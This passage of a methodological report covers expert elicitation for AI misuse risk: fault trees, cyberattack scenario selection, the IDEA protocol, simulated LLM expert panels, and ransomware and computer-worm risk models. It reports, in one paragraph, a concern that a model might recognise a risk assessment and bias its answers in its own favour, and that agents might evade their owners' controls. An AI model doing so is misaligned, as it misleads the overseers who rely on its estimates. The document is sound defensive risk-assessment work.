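A follow-up study repeated the result and also found that people who saw an incomplete tree judged starting failures overall to be less likely than people who saw the full tree did. If the same holds for misuse, an incomplete list of pathways will make a panel underestimate the total risk as well as misjudge which pathways matter most.

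An AI misuse panel could well do worse than the car mechanics. The mechanics certainly knew that ignition systems fail, but the panel's members may never have come across the missing pathway.

### Ways to find what is missing

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three possible explanations for why people assign too little probability to "other". Roughly, people may be unable to think of the missing causes (availability), be unsure which branch a cause belongs to (ambiguity), or trust whoever drew the tree to have covered the main causes (credibility). Each explanation suggests a different remedy. Prompts would help with the first problem and clearer definitions with the second. If the problem is misplaced trust, the organisers should avoid showing a finished-looking diagram at the start.

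An "other" branch is worth including, but it didn't solve the problem in the car experiments, where every tree had one. It probably works better if experts have to list specific items in it. For example, before estimating the share of false invoices that come from "other" sources, each expert could name three such sources, even far-fetched ones.

Independent lists are another remedy. Each expert writes down pathways before seeing anyone else's, so that nobody starts from the same incomplete tree. The overlap between lists also gives a rough idea of how much everyone has missed, using a formula that ecologists use to estimate animal populations. If one fraud investigator lists 20 pathways, another lists 15, and 10 appear on both lists, the estimated total is:

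20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30

Together the two investigators have named 25 pathways, so about five are probably missing. The formula assumes that the investigators think independently and that every pathway is equally easy to think of. Two detectives from the same squad have seen the same cases, so their lists will overlap more and the estimate will be too low. It would be better to ask people from different fields, such as a detective and an accountant.

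Experts can also work backward from the harm. *Fault Tree Analysis*, a teaching text from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, tells analysts to find the immediate, necessary and sufficient causes of the harm, then to do the same for each of those causes, level by level. Starting with immediate causes keeps people from jumping straight to a familiar one, such as a phishing email.

Slovic and colleagues also list ways in which experts have overlooked routes to disaster, and a panel could use their list as prompts. One is failing to consider human error, such as when operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant repeatedly misdiagnosed the reactor's problems and took the wrong actions. Another is failing to see that a single event can defeat several safeguards at once. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, one fire damaged all five emergency core cooling systems because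 the control cables ran close together. Similarly, in invoice fraud, a criminal who controls a supplier's real mailbox may get past the customer's mail filter and also answer the email in which the bookkeeper asks whether the new bank details are correct.

### Selecting cyberattacks by actor, target and vector

SaferAI's approach to AI-assisted cyberattacks resembles morphological analysis. Murray and colleagues combined actors with targets, then combined those pairs with attack vectors. They took the actors from RAND's five operational capacity levels. For targets, they sorted American and British lists of critical infrastructure sectors into four groups. For vectors, they started with a list of seven attack types in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Google DeepMind. Murray and colleagues found that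 some of these, such as phishing, were only one step of an attack, so they worked with cybersecurity experts to define fuller sequences.

They then applied four rules to the combinations. They favoured attacks that have been common in the past and removed unrealistic combinations, such as amateurs attacking critical infrastructure. They kept only those in which they expected AI to provide a non-negligible uplift, by making attacks more likely to succeed, more numerous or able to reach better-defended targets. They also removed near-duplicates.

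Nine scenarios remained, which the team refined over several rounds with four cybersecurity experts:

| Actor level | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| OC1 | Phishing and business email compromise |
| OC2 | Data theft and extortion; breaking into networks and selling the access |
| OC3 | Denial of service; ransomware against a small company; ransomware against a large company |
| OC4 | Sabotage of a small infrastructure facility; sabotage of a large one |
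| OC5 | Espionage |

The Norwegian group removed combinations it thought could not happen. SaferAI also left out attacks that do happen, because each model takes a lot of work and the team wanted to focus on those where AI matters most. The nine scenarios are therefore a sample, so adding up their risks would not give the total risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks.

The realism rule can also conflict with the uplift rule. Amateurs generally cannot attack critical infrastructure today, which is a reason to drop the scenario, but if AI enabled them to, the uplift would be enormous. SaferAI addresses part of this problem by pairing models that have the same level of attacker but different targets. One pair covers a small company and a large company, and another makes the same comparison for infrastructure facilities. Comparing the models in each pair shows whether AI helps attackers move up to better-defended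 targets. But none of SaferAI's nine models covers an amateur attacking infrastructure.

The uplift rule depends on a forecast that the team made before it built the models. The finished models indicated uplift from the AI systems of the time in seven of the nine scenarios, so in the other two the team had expected uplift that the models did not show. That kind of error is easy to find, but if the team dropped a scenario because it wrongly expected no uplift, the mistake would go unnoticed because the team never modeled that scenario.

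### Looking for the expensive stages

Rodriguez and colleagues began by analysing more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with records of past incidents from Google's threat intelligence group and the security company Mandiant. They then chose seven types of attack that were common, could do severe damage and seemed likely to benefit from AI: phishing, malicious software, denial of service, interception of communications, two kinds of attack on websites, and attacks that exploit previously unknown flaws.

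The observed attempts are good evidence that somebody wants to use AI in these ways, but weaker evidence about attackers as a whole. One main source covered the use of Google's Gemini models by hacking groups that Google already knew about, so it would not include attackers who used another company's model or ran an open one on their own computers.

The team then looked for bottlenecks, the stages that pose the greatest obstacles to an attacker. It argues that the main danger of AI in this field is that it could sharply reduce the time, money or skill needed for stages that have always required a lot. Reducing these requirements changes little if they were already low.

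To find the expensive phases, the researchers picked 13 very damaging attacks since 2010 and recruited ten of Google's offensive security experts. Each expert took two attacks and estimated how many days of work and how much money a Google security expert of median skill would need to repeat each phase without AI. The experts gave ranges and confidence ratings, then reviewed a colleague's estimates or had a colleague review theirs. The researchers converted the working days to dollars at a salary of $500,000 a year and defined a bottleneck as any phase that used at least 10% of an attack's total resources.

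The most common bottleneck was weaponisation, which means preparing the tools for an attack. It was a bottleneck in nine cases and averaged about 36% of the cost. Reconnaissance, or gathering information about the target, was a bottleneck in seven cases and averaged about 19%. A single case can change the averages considerably. Attackers' actions inside a network cost $525,000 on average, but $16,500 without the 2020 SolarWinds espionage attack.

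The same test applies to invoice fraud. Suppose writing messages accounts for 5% of the gang's costs, while obtaining bank accounts and moving the money accounts for 60%. Only the second is a bottleneck. Even if AI wrote every message for free, each fraud would cost only 5% less. This fits Lukošiūtė and Swanda's suggestion that writing was not what limited phishing.

However, cost shares can mislead. A stage that requires a corrupt bank employee, for example, may be cheap for a gang that knows one and impossible for other gangs. The experts also estimated costs for a single successful attack. A gang that sends thousands of invoices pays to write all of them but needs to move money only when a firm pays, so the cost of writing may affect the number of attempts more than its 5% share suggests. Finally, a salary of $500,000 overstates the cost of labour relative to equipment for a gang whose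 members earn far less.

SaferAI took its starting list of attacks from Google DeepMind, so agreement between the two lists does not independently confirm that they are complete. Both teams also favoured attacks that have been common in the past. This is sensible when resources are limited, but it biases the selection against attacks that nobody could carry out before AI. A panel can reduce this problem with little effort by keeping a short list of the most severe pathways it rejected, with the reasons, and reviewing the list whenever a much more capable model comes out.

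## Choosing experts and running the sessions

A panel on AI misuse needs people who understand the field of harm, attacker behaviour, defence, and what current AI models can do. For invoice fraud, the panel could include an accountant who knows how small firms pay their bills, a detective who knows how gangs pick victims and move money, a bank's fraud analyst who knows which payments banks stop, and a person who tests AI models. Very few people could cover all four areas alone.

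Participants in Jackson and colleagues' 22-person workshop thought that an expert needs to know both the field of harm and AI development to give meaningful estimates. Few people have worked in both. Knowledge of AI also goes out of date fast, so a detective who last tried a chatbot in 2023 may badly underestimate what a gang can now do with AI. Jackson and colleagues expect a working understanding of AI to spread, which should ease the shortage of suitable experts.

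Until then, the obvious substitute is a mixed panel whose members talk to each other before anyone combines their estimates. Whether better writing fools a bookkeeper depends on both the writing and the bookkeeper. If the detective underrates the AI model and the model tester overrates bookkeepers' gullibility, averaging their guesses does not produce an informed answer.

### Who makes a good panellist

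Someone can know a subject well and still estimate badly. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes between knowing a field, adapting that knowledge to new circumstances, and expressing it accurately in numbers. A detective who has investigated fraud for 20 years may have only the first skill, but judging how AI could be misused depends heavily on the other two.

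Experience, publications and recommendations from peers are very poor predictors of who will estimate well, according to Hemming, Burgman and colleagues in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*. Past performance on similar questions is the best predictor, but organisers rarely have a record of it. The guide advises accepting anyone who can understand the questions and working hard to make the group varied.

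Some organisers might prefer professional forecasters, who are used to probabilities. Jackson's participants thought that good generalists could match specialists on some questions, but doubted that they could on highly technical ones. In its later study, SaferAI had forecasters run the discussion and probe the specialists' reasoning. That seems a sensible compromise, since a forecaster can notice an overconfident answer about malicious software without being able to write such software.

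### Size, conflicts of interest and secrecy

The guide recommends 10 to 20 people for making estimates, because estimates improve only slightly once a group has more than 6 to 12 members. A panel looking for attack pathways may keep benefiting from new members past that point, provided they come from different fields, because each may know of a crime that the others don't.

Organisers can expect many experts to decline or drop out. For the pilot study in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, SaferAI invited 20 experts and 11 accepted. Two then couldn't attend and two left after an hour, so seven answered every question. For its larger study, SaferAI approached 43 experts and nine agreed. At that rate, a panel of ten would take about 48 invitations. Murray and colleagues estimate that the work takes up to a month of part-time effort for a single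 risk model, so the people who accept are likely to be those whose employers can spare them or have an interest in the result.

Conflicts of interest are hard to avoid because the people who know most about AI models often work for the companies that sell them. Those companies have a reason to prefer low estimates, while a firm that sells safety tests might gain from high ones. Jackson's participants wanted to bar organisations from auditing developers they also provide services to. A panel could apply a milder version of that rule by letting a developer's staff present evidence and answer questions, but not submit estimates. SaferAI's pilot split colleagues from the same organisation between its two groups, which at least stopped one employer from dominating a discussion.

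Anonymity helps reduce deference to senior people. It also helps with conflicts of interest, because employees can give estimates that their employers would dislike. The guide suggests that experts choose code names. These offer less protection when experts discuss their estimates, because anyone who argues on a call for a 60% chance of disaster will be easy to match with the 60% on the chart.

A good pathway is also partly a plan for an attack. Jackson's participants favoured tiered disclosure, in which organisers share general findings widely but give detailed scenarios and numbers only to trusted technical bodies. For example, a fraud panel could publish its finding that moving the money is the hardest stage but withhold the ways around that difficulty. But most outsiders then cannot check the estimates. Some participants also wanted legal protection for people who disclose a danger before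 anyone has fixed it, because people who fear being sued may keep quiet. The guide recommends storing records in encrypted folders and limiting how long organisers keep them.

### The IDEA protocol, round by round

SaferAI used IDEA ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), a modified Delphi procedure, for both of its studies. IDEA was developed after the Australian government asked for help with biosecurity decisions.

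Before the first round, the organisers ask at least two specialists to check the questions for ambiguity, then hold a meeting to explain the process. The experts next investigate the questions on their own. They may consult any source and anyone outside the panel, but not each other. Suppose the event is that police in Ireland will announce, by the end of 2027, the arrest of a fraud gang that let an AI agent choose its victims. The three-point question would be:

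1. Realistically, what is the lowest plausible probability that this will happen?
2. Realistically, what is the highest plausible probability?
3. Realistically, what is your best guess?

Starting with the extremes makes experts think of reasons why the answer might be surprising, whereas experts who start with a best guess tend to stay close to it. The words "realistically" and "plausible" discourage experts from giving the safe but useless range of 0 to 100%.

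For quantities, there is a fourth question, which is how confident the expert is that the true value lies within the range. Say an expert is asked how many of 100 false invoices that reach bookkeepers will lead to a payment, and answers 10 at the lowest, 40 at the highest and 20 as a best guess, with 60% confidence. Another expert may have given a range with 90% confidence, so the organisers convert every range to the same level, often 80%, by stretching or shrinking it around the best guess:

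Lower bound: 20 − (20 − 10) × 80/60 ≈ 7

Upper bound: 20 + (40 − 20) × 80/60 ≈ 47

It would be simpler to ask everyone for an 80% range, but experts are less overconfident when they state their own level of confidence.

In the discussion, everyone sees the estimates under code names, and a facilitator asks about the differences between them, such as what would have to happen for the number to be very high. The experts don't have to agree, because the aim is to share evidence and find out whether they understood the question in the same way.

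In one of the guide's examples, six people estimated the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on part of the Great Barrier Reef. Five gave best guesses of 0.5 or less, but the average of all six was 10.16, so the sixth, code-named LouLou, must have guessed about 60. After the discussion, LouLou and two others revised their answers and the average fell to 0.32. The true figure was 0.14.

The experts make their second estimates privately. The organisers then combine them, usually by averaging the lowest values, the best guesses and the highest values separately. This method is easy to explain but, as the guide acknowledges, it performed poorly in two large comparisons with a more complex method, which fits a probability distribution to each expert's answers and then combines the distributions.

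There is reasonable evidence that the whole procedure helps. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues randomly assigned 76 people to eight groups and asked them to predict 14 measurements on the Great Barrier Reef, such as water temperature and turtle strandings. The groups' pooled answers were almost always better than those of individuals, and both improved after people discussed and revised their answers. However, predicting AI misuse is different because attackers can change their plans in response to predictions, and a panel's answers cannot all be checked as quickly as the study's were.

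The protocol also needs time. SaferAI's two-hour pilot gave each question 15 minutes, including five for discussion, so each member of a five-person group had about a minute to speak. In the larger study, experts worked through the questions in their own time and met for a workshop between the two rounds.

### Delphi, workshops and interviews

In the original Delphi method, which RAND researchers developed in the 1950s, the experts communicate only through a facilitator's written summaries, and the rounds continue until their answers converge. Because nobody has to meet, the method suits large panels and people who would not speak freely in front of each other. But misunderstandings can persist for several rounds when experts cannot question one another, and aiming for convergence puts pressure on people who disagree. The method is also slow. *Scalable Delphi* gives three to four months as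 typical for three rounds, while the IDEA guide allows two to six weeks once the questions are ready.

An open workshop is better for finding pathways. If an accountant mentions that small firms often change banks in January, a detective may realise that this would be a good time to send false bank details, which neither would have put on a form. But the first pathway anyone mentions can shape the rest of the conversation, so each person should write a list beforehand.

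Interviews avoid that problem and suit sensitive material, because an investigator can describe a case to one interviewer that they would not describe to a group. An interviewer can also give the expert cards naming actors, targets and means, and ask which belong together and why. However, nobody challenges the expert's answers unless the interviewer knows the field.

| Format | Finding pathways | Estimating them |
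|---|---|---|
| IDEA | Fair: discussion may turn up a missing pathway, but the questions are already fixed | Good for small panels |
| Classic Delphi | Fair: experts can add written suggestions between rounds | Good for large or scattered panels |
| Open workshop | Good if people make their own lists first | Poor: confident speakers can sway the rest |
| Interviews | Good, especially for confidential cases | Fair: answers are independent, but nobody compares their reasons |

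A sensible order would be interviews first, then a workshop to connect the stages, and IDEA once the pathways are specific enough to estimate.

### What the 272-expert study measured

In late 2025, researchers at MIT, the University of Queensland and elsewhere questioned 272 experts over three rounds for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the largest recent Delphi study of AI risk. The study did not map attack pathways. It used a five-level scale of harm, with the highest level, catastrophe, defined by examples such as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation.

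The experts estimated that 18 of the 24 risk categories had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if organisations and governments added no new safeguards. They rated expected severity highest for AI with dangerous capabilities (a 21.5% chance of catastrophe) and competitive dynamics between developers or states (16.6%). With pragmatic safeguards, five categories, including weapons and cyberattacks, stayed above 10%, and all 24 stayed above 5%. The experts considered AI users and the public the most vulnerable, and developers and governments the most responsible for reducing the risks.

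These figures summarise what a large group of experts believes and could help a government decide which risks to examine first, but they do not show how the harms would come about. The paper notes that experts may have imagined different causal pathways to the same level of harm. For example, two experts could both give "weapons and cyberattacks" a 15% chance of catastrophe, one thinking of a pandemic and the other of a long power cut. A safeguard against one would do little about the other.

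The financial threshold has the same problem. A single attack could cost $100 billion, but so could four million invoice frauds at $25,000 each. The categories also overlap, so nobody can add up the percentages. For example, an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could come under either weapons or dangerous capabilities. As the paper describes the scale, "severe" losses end at $10 billion and catastrophic ones begin above $100 billion, so a $50 billion loss has no level.

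Increasing the number of experts to 2,720 would make the averages steadier, but each average would still combine answers about different events. A pathway panel of ten could at least find out that the pandemic and the power cut need separate questions.

### Predicting what an adversary will decide

Some stages depend on a decision by someone trying to outwit an opponent. For example, if banks start delaying payments to new accounts, a gang might wait, switch to smaller sums or move to another country. Experts who know gangs well might seem the right people to ask which it would choose.

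Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong, who study forecasting, tested this kind of judgement on real conflicts, such as pay disputes and company takeovers. They disguised each conflict, described it to participants and asked which of several listed decisions the parties would make. In *Value of Expertise for Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts* (2007), participants gave their judgement without further preparation. In *Role Thinking* (2011), others first imagined themselves in the position of each party. For comparison, groups of students took the parties' roles and acted out the conflict, and the researchers treated each group's decision as its forecast. This method is called simulated interaction.

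| Method | Participants | Correct forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing at random | | 28% |
| Unaided judgement | Novices | 29% |
| Unaided judgement | Experts | 32% |
| Imagining the roles | Novices | 33% |
| Imagining the roles | Experts | 31% |
| Simulated interaction | Novices | 60% |

Neither expertise nor imagining the roles helped much, probably because a decision in a conflict depends on a series of moves and responses that one person cannot easily work through alone. The two papers used slightly different sets of conflicts, but that could hardly explain a gap between about 30% and 60%.

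A fraud panel could use the same method by having some members play the gang and others the bank. The results might not carry over fully, because Green and Armstrong's conflicts mostly involved a few identifiable parties who knew they were in a dispute, while a bank faces many gangs it has never heard of. Accountants may also not play criminals well. Still, the experiments are a good reason to distrust a panel's confident opinions about what attackers "would never do", including those it used to rule out combinations during the consistency check.

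### Language models as substitute experts

Because experts are scarce and slow, SaferAI also tried a panel of simulated ones. It wrote five detailed personas, such as a "red team operator" who attacks companies' systems with their permission to find weaknesses, and gave each to a copy of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each copy first worked out which capabilities an AI system would need to solve a given benchmark task. It then made an estimate, checked it for over- and underconfidence, and gave a final number with reasons. SaferAI averaged the five numbers. It ran only one round because a second had made little difference in early trials.

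SaferAI compared these answers with those of its nine human experts on one ransomware scenario. Murray and colleagues report that the simulated panel's probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often lower, by up to 70%. Because these gaps multiply, the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk was in some cases more than ten times the simulated panel's. The simulated experts' answers also varied less than the humans' did, and sometimes implied that an AI system able to solve a harder task would help attackers less.

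The close match on probabilities is less impressive than it looks, because probabilities cannot go above 100% and both panels started from the same baseline figures. It is also unclear how good the human answers were. In SaferAI's pilot, two groups of human experts answered identical questions, and *Scalable Delphi* found that the groups differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. A simulated panel using GPT-5.1 differed from the first human group by only 5.0 points, and one using Claude Opus 4.1 by 12.8. A model can therefore match one panel of experts closely and still be far from another.

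Five personas are not equivalent to five experts. In *Scalable Delphi*, different personas on the same model initially gave answers 2.4 points apart, while the same persona on two different models gave answers 4.8 points apart. After the panellists had seen a summary of each other's views, the gap between personas shrank to 0.5 points, but the gap between models was still 4.4. Using several models would therefore add more variety than adding personas. The direction of the error also varies, so organisers cannot correct for it with a fixed adjustment. On counts of attackers and attacks, Claude Opus 4.1 gave higher numbers than the human experts, whereas SaferAI's panel had given lower ones.

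Simulated panels are good at exposing badly worded questions. One question in the ransomware study asked how much victims pay, and was meant to cover only those who do pay. The briefing said that 30% of victims pay and that the average payment among them is $550,000. Most of the simulated experts multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000. *Scalable Delphi* traced the mistake through the models' written reasoning, reworded the question and ran it again, after which GPT-5.1's answers came within 6% of the human median. Organisers could use a trial run like this to test their questions before taking up a human panel's time.

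Participants in Jackson's workshop disagreed about whether models should go further and replace human experts. The arguments in favour were that experts are scarce and expensive and that, in early results, models' estimates correlated well with human estimates or with known answers. Some participants objected that the method is new and that nobody has shown its estimates of real-world risk to be accurate. Jackson and colleagues add that the models' answers depend on the training data, which someone could manipulate, and that policymakers may not trust the answers.

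Jackson and colleagues also warn of circularity, since the systems that estimate the risk are closely related to the systems that pose it. A more capable model might recognise that it is in a risk assessment and bias its answers in its own favour. This matters less for invoice fraud than for questions such as whether an AI agent would evade its owner's controls, where a human panel seems much safer. They do not rule out using models, but they call for proper validation and for combining the models' estimates with human oversight.

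### Signs of a poor session

Organisers can detect several problems from the records of a session:

- First-round answers cluster around a number in the briefing. SaferAI told its pilot experts that the gang had a 25% chance of success without AI, and their averages for the easiest task were around 30%. They may have been right, or they may have anchored on the 25%. The IDEA guide advises holding back background data until after the first round. When the question is about uplift, experts need a baseline, but organisers could give half the panel a different one and see whether the answers follow it.
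- Estimates converge although nobody has offered a new reason. In the ransomware study, one measure of the spread among the human experts fell from 0.73 to 0.55 between rounds, yet they seldom mentioned the group's average in their explanations. Asking people to write down why they changed a number makes false consensus easier to spot.
- Experts are answering different questions. SaferAI had to exclude two people's answers from its pilot after discovering that they had misread the question.
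- An expert gives the same answer throughout, or ignores the evidence. One person in the ransomware study gave identical estimates for every level of AI capability, and one gave a figure three times lower than the baseline. Tiredness is a possible cause, and the guide suggests at most 15 to 20 questions a day.
- The final report contains only an average. If five experts put a pathway at 2% and a sixth puts it at 50%, the average is 10%, which none of them believes. The sixth may have misunderstood, as LouLou perhaps did, or may be the only one who has seen a gang do it. Publishing every second-round estimate with its reasons lets readers judge for themselves.
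- The people who disagreed have left. The guide excludes anyone who drops out after the first round from the final figures, so organisers should check whether the dropouts' first answers differed from everyone else's.

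## Estimating how likely a pathway is

Once a panel has estimated each stage of a pathway, someone has to combine the numbers. For crimes that many people attempt, Murray and colleagues multiply four factors:

Expected yearly harm = actors × attempts per actor per year × probability that all steps succeed × damage per success

Suppose 50 gangs each send 200 false invoices a year, each invoice has a 2% chance of success, and each success costs the victim $10,000. (These figures are invented.) Then:

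50 × 200 × 0.02 × $10,000 = $2 million

If AI triples the number of attempts and raises the chance of success to 3%, the result is:

50 × 600 × 0.03 × $10,000 = $9 million

Harm grows 4.5 times because the two effects multiply (3 × 1.5). Murray and colleagues call growth in the number of attacks "volume uplift" and growth in the chance of success "efficacy uplift". They divide the total increase between the two by taking logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. Here log 3 ÷ log 4.5 is 0.73, so volume uplift accounts for 73% of the increase and efficacy uplift for 27%.

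Expected harm is an average, so very different risks can have the same value. An expected harm of $2 million a year could come from 200 ordinary frauds or from a one in 1,000 chance of a $2 billion disaster. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability that harm exceeds a given amount, and that experts find rare, extreme losses hard to estimate intuitively.

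The formula is also awkward for attacks that nobody carries out today. If no amateurs attack power stations, the baseline number of actors is zero, and any multiplier leaves it at zero. The panel would have to guess how many amateurs would start, which is harder than judging how much an existing crime will grow.

### A baseline for ransomware

SaferAI's ransomware model for small and medium firms shows how the formula works with real data. In this scenario, a gang of about ten professionals breaks into a company with 75 to 250 employees, steals its data, encrypts its files and demands a ransom. SaferAI first estimated the baseline.

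Nobody publishes the number of such gangs, so the team narrowed down a larger group. It estimated that about 700 gangs and individuals carry out ransomware attacks using software supplied by other criminals, and that about 200 of them are gangs of the right size. It assumed that 40% of those 200 go after firms of this size (80 gangs), that 40% of those 80 both steal and encrypt data (32), and that 29% of those 32 get in by the method in the scenario, which leaves about ten.

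The team estimated the number of attempts per gang in three ways. They estimated a limit of about 150 a year from staff time, 350 from past successes, and 400 from the income a gang needs to keep its members motivated. They chose 200, giving most weight to staff time.

| Factor | Low (5th percentile) | Most likely | High (95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 75 | 200 | 500 |
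| Ransom per successful attack | $50,000 | $165,000 | $400,000 |
| Recovery cost per successful attack | $300,000 | $650,000 | $1.5 million |

The attack has nine steps that can fail, from getting into the network to encrypting the files. Multiplying their most likely probabilities gives the baseline chance of success:

0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.85 × 0.65 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.85 × 0.8 ≈ 6.4%

Ten gangs making 200 attempts each would therefore succeed 128 times a year. At $815,000 per success, including recovery costs, the yearly harm would be about $104 million. This only approximates the model's output, which also takes the ranges into account. Changing only the number of gangs from 1 to 40 would raise the yearly harm from about $10 million to $417 million.

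The baseline is also inconsistent. The estimates of 350 and 400 attempts are based on a success rate of about 10%, but the model uses 6.4%. Using 6.4% would raise them to about 550 and 625, both above the top of the range in the table. The team may still be right to trust the estimate based on staff time, but the range looks too narrow.

### From benchmark scores to uplift

To estimate what AI adds, the researchers used two benchmarks as risk indicators. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench uses real software flaws that people reported for rewards. The researchers ranked the Cybench tasks by how long the fastest human team took to solve them. BountyBench has no reliable measure of difficulty, so they combined four rankings made with language models and had a cybersecurity expert check part of the result.

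The nine human experts considered five tasks from each benchmark. For each task, they assumed that an AI model could solve it and every easier task, then estimated how the factors in the ransomware model would change.

Real AI models don't solve tasks strictly in order of difficulty. The best BountyBench result available to the team came from an OpenAI model that had found five flaws, ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in difficulty. Those ranks add up to 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and adding 15 would exceed 113, so the team treated the model as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks and nothing harder. The model had actually solved only two of those 14, along with three much harder ones. An expert's answer about the imaginary model may therefore be a poor guide to the real one.

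To save time, the team didn't ask about any factor with a baseline probability of at least 85%. Four of the nine steps therefore kept their baseline values, which multiply to 59%. Even if an AI model made the other five steps certain, the chance of success would rise only from 6.4% to 59%, about a ninefold increase. The numbers of gangs and attempts have no such limit, and the experts disagreed far more about quantities like these than about probabilities.

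Their reasons are more informative than the size of the disagreement. Some doubted that AI would create many new gangs, because the main obstacle is being accepted by the criminals who supply the ransomware, one group of whom demanded a deposit of one bitcoin. Others thought newcomers could manage without a supplier. The experts broadly agreed that AI would save technical work, but some asked whether gangs would want to attack more often if doing so made them easier to catch. A better hacking benchmark would not show whether newcomers need a supplier or whether gangs would want to attack more often.

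Experts have reason to be less certain when they disagree with most of the group, so Murray and colleagues checked whether each expert gave wider ranges for estimates further from the group's average. The correlation ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 between experts. Some were apparently much better than others at recognising when they might be wrong.

### What the benchmarks still measure

The model's "state of the art" setting uses scores available in October 2025. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved 55% of the Cybench tasks on which Anthropic tested it, and the best BountyBench score for finding flaws was 12.5%. Murray and colleagues thought the BountyBench score was probably too low even then, because the public leaderboard did not include newer models.

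Both figures are now badly out of date. Cybench scores had already risen from 12.5% in May 2024 to 55% in 2025, and AI models' hacking ability has improved a lot since. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) compares two Anthropic models on the same set of flaws in the Firefox browser. Claude Opus 4.6 turned them into working attacks twice in several hundred attempts, while Claude Mythos, which Anthropic previewed in April 2026, did so 181 times.

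Cybench is therefore probably no longer useful for distinguishing between the best models, and the old BountyBench score does not show what they can do. SaferAI's risk model also has a "saturated" setting for an AI that reliably solves every task. The team intended it to represent future models, but it is probably now the better description of the strongest current ones. However, once a model solves every task, further progress does not change the risk estimate. The team's selection rules call for benchmarks that models have not yet saturated, so an update would need harder tasks and new expert estimates for them.

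The two benchmarks could still be useful for weaker models, including those that criminals can run on their own computers. Neither was ever a good indicator for persuasion. Many of the experts found it hard to infer from a hacking score whether AI would help a gang negotiate a ransom.

### The network and the simulation

SaferAI combines the estimates in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each node is an uncertain quantity and each arrow shows that one quantity depends on another. Arrows run from the benchmarks to the factors they are used to estimate, and from each attack step to the next. When a user selects the hardest task that an AI model can solve, the estimates that depend on it change together.

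The network then needs a full range of possibilities for each factor, so the team fits a curve to each expert's lowest, highest and best guesses. For quantities, the average of the fitted curve is:

(minimum + 4 × most likely value + maximum) ÷ 6

If the number of gangs had to be between 1 and 40 and was most likely 10, the average would be (1 + 4 × 10 + 40) ÷ 6 = 13.5. The average is higher than 10 because the range extends much further above 10 than below it.

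In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer draws a random value from each curve, multiplies the values and repeats this many times. The results show how often the yearly harm would be small, large or enormous. In each run, SaferAI takes every value from the same expert, to avoid combining estimates in a way that no expert proposed. For example, suppose one expert thinks AI will double both the number of attempts and the chance of success, and another expects no change. Their totals are 4 and 1 times the baseline, which average 2.5. Averaging each factor first would instead give 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25.

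With the human experts' estimates, the simulation showed a large increase in risk at both AI settings. A minority of very bad outcomes raised the average so much that at least three-quarters of the runs fell below it. Murray and colleagues left out any improvement in defences, and they advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

The ranges can also mislead. Murray and colleagues give two reasons why the AI of 2025 reduced total risk in their models of the two cyber scenarios without uplift. The simulated experts thought that unreliable AI tools might get in attackers' way, and they gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had. In the example above, replacing the range of 1 to 40 gangs with 5 to 15 would lower the average from 13.5 to 10, even though the best guess is still 10. A panel should therefore check whether a change in risk comes from the best guesses or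 only from the shape of the ranges.

### A simpler model for computer worms

A worm is malicious software that spreads from computer to computer by itself. Halstead and Righetti, who work at GovAI, a non-profit research organisation, studied worms that wipe, encrypt or corrupt data. The two best-known examples, WannaCry and NotPetya, both spread in 2017. Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry caused about $1 billion of damage and NotPetya about $10 billion.

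Both worms relied on leaked attack tools that the US National Security Agency had developed. Halstead and Righetti call such tools "elite exploits", meaning that they work against widely used software, give the attacker extensive control and need no mistake by the victim. Building one is much harder than the other parts of making a worm, so they consider what would happen if AI removed that obstacle. In their main scenario, a test shows that an AI model that is free to download and has no safeguards enables a quarter of moderately skilled hackers, working alone, to develop an elite exploit within three months.

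The model is much simpler than SaferAI's. It divides attackers into five levels of ability, based on RAND's scale, and estimates two probabilities for each level: that its members could launch such a worm within the year, and that at least one of them would be willing to. Their product, p, is the chance of an attack from that level. The chance of at least one attack from any level is:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)

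Multiplying the result by the likely damage gives the expected harm from the first major worm of the year. The estimate excludes later worms because the first might prompt better defences or inspire imitators.

Halstead and Righetti now think the number of attackers should have been a separate factor, as it is in SaferAI's formula. The survey put the number of moderately skilled hackers at between 10,000 and 100,000. If there are 50,000, and each independently has a one in 10,000 chance of being willing to release a worm, the chance that at least one is willing is over 99%. A respondent who thinks of a typical hacker could easily give a far lower probability.

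The survey took place between July 2025 and January 2026. Of 33 people invited, 13 superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments) and eight cybersecurity experts took part in the first wave. All 13 superforecasters but only four experts answered the second wave, which asked about capability and willingness over a full year. The respondents read a 16-page briefing that left out Halstead and Righetti's own estimates. They also estimated the overall risk directly. Halstead and Righetti set the damage from a single attack themselves, at $1 billion to $150 billion.

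| Estimate | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026, with the AI capability | 41% | 15% |
| Increase over the baseline chance | 3.5 times | 3 times |
| Expected damage from all such worms in 2026, baseline | $15 billion | $10 billion |
| Expected damage from all such worms in 2026, with the AI capability | $67 billion | $33 billion |

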